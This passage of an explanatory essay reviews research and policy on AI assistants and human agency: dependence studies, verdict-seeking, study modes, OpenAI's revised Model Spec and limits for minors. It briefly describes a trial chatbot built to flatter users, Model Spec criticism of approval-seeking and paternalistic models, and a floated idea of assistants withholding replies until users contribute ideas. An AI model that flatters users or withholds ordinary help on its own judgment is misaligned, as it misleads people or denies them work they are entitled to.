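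*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describe a randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT. Participants were assigned a text chatbot, one with a neutral voice or one with an engaging voice, and had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But the trial did not assign how much participants used the chatbot, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Research on internet use suggests that loneliness both causes and results from problematic use.

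### Asking AI for a verdict

Cheng and colleagues came closer to studying how people form goals. They distinguish questions that ask AI for a verdict, such as "What should my fitness goals be?", from questions that help someone decide, such as "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" They built a tool that sorted people's own chat histories this way, and 52 Americans shared their results, which covered about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

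Over the period, people asked AI steadily more often to make decisions and interpret situations for them (r = 0.80 with time), and less often for a range of options. The correlation doesn't show how large the increase was. All 52 people had used AI regularly for personal matters, so they can't represent users in general.

The sorting is also rather strict. It counts a request to draft an email asking a professor for an extension because of illness as handing over judgement, even though the student has already decided what she wants and why, and may only need help wording it politely.

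Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent kind of request, and participants tended to underestimate how often they asked for verdicts. After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 thought they used it about the right amount. Nineteen planned to rely less on its verdicts. The study did not measure whether they followed through, and the chess players who kept pressing their button give some reason to doubt that they did.

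People seem readier to ask AI for a verdict than to ask one another. In a separate experiment, 520 people discussed a personal decision with an AI, but some were told their partner was human. Those who knew it was an AI asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those told it was human. The AI was playing a human with the second group, so its style may explain some of the difference.

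Cheng and colleagues also used data from a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 people to one of three chatbots. One flattered its users, one challenged them, and a balanced one did neither. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. So a company can change how people use its assistant, though here the difference was only about one message in a hundred. The result also suggests that disagreeing with users isn't enough to make them more independent, since a chatbot that tells people they are wrong is still giving them verdicts.

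### Products that hold back

Companies have some freedom to do better, since rival models got very different scores on *HumanAgencyBench*. Several also offer study modes that ask questions before giving answers. Google's Guided Learning has the best evidence, because the trial in Sierra Leone measured both how much students used it and what they learned. But teachers ran those lessons, and the trial doesn't show how many students would choose the more demanding mode at home, where they can open ordinary Gemini just as easily.

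Ordinary assistants can ask questions too. At an Aspen Institute event in June, Jack Clark said that Claude had begun asking people clarifying questions about their requests, which he described as "forcing a person to engage their brain more" (Semafor, *Jack Clark*, 2026). He said future assistants might even withhold a reply until the user had contributed an original idea, although this was not yet in Anthropic's product plans. Semafor doubts that users want the extra effort, and reports no measurements of whether the questions make people think more.

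Clarifying questions may not help Emil learn much. He can answer "Should the fox be red or brown?" without learning anything about programming, while "What did you change before it broke?" would require him to think about the code. Either question might improve the finished game, so a company that measured only the game's quality could not tell which kind of question helped him learn.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for people's long-term well-being. They compare it to a good coach or therapist, who is willing to tell people what they don't want to hear. Users would choose the mode themselves, which would make it hard to evaluate. People who choose it may already be more capable than those who don't, so they could look more capable after a year even if the mode had no effect. A company could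 avoid this problem by inviting a random half of its users to try the mode, then comparing everyone it invited with everyone it didn't.

### Human agency in OpenAI's rules

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Human agency is now one of the spec's five central values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is a higher standard than doing what they ask.

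In Model Spec passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI criticises models that optimise for immediate approval. It also criticises models that privately decide what someone "really" wants, which it considers a risk of paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they may regret it, but should then leave the decision to them.

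Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. Emil's request is a hard case. If he thought about it, he might want to learn how his game works, but he has asked for a repair and is in a hurry. The passages on reflection seem to allow the model to offer an explanation and still fix the code. He would probably ignore the offer, and after the tenth time he would find it annoying.

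Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook. The company is testing new training methods to teach the values. Even a model that followed every rule might not make people more capable, because the rules describe the model's behavior rather than its effect on users. To find out, OpenAI would have to test what users can do on their own after some months of use.

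### Limits for minors

Companies and lawmakers have gone further when the user is a child. The best-known case is Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Families sued the company over the deaths of teenagers who had used the service. In October 2025, the company announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these conversations to two hours a day, and the ban took effect in late November.

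A California law that took effect in January 2026 is milder. It requires companion chatbot companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

Both measures target attachment and long sessions. A company can easily count the accounts it has restricted or the reminders it has sent, but it can't tell from those counts whether teenagers became less dependent. A teenager who loses access to one chatbot may move to another, so researchers would need to follow teenagers across services.

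Time limits are also a poor fit for schoolwork and hobbies. If lawmakers extended the three-hour reminder to general assistants, it might interrupt Nora during a long repair she was doing mostly by herself. Emil would never see it, because he gets his working copy and closes the laptop within ten minutes.
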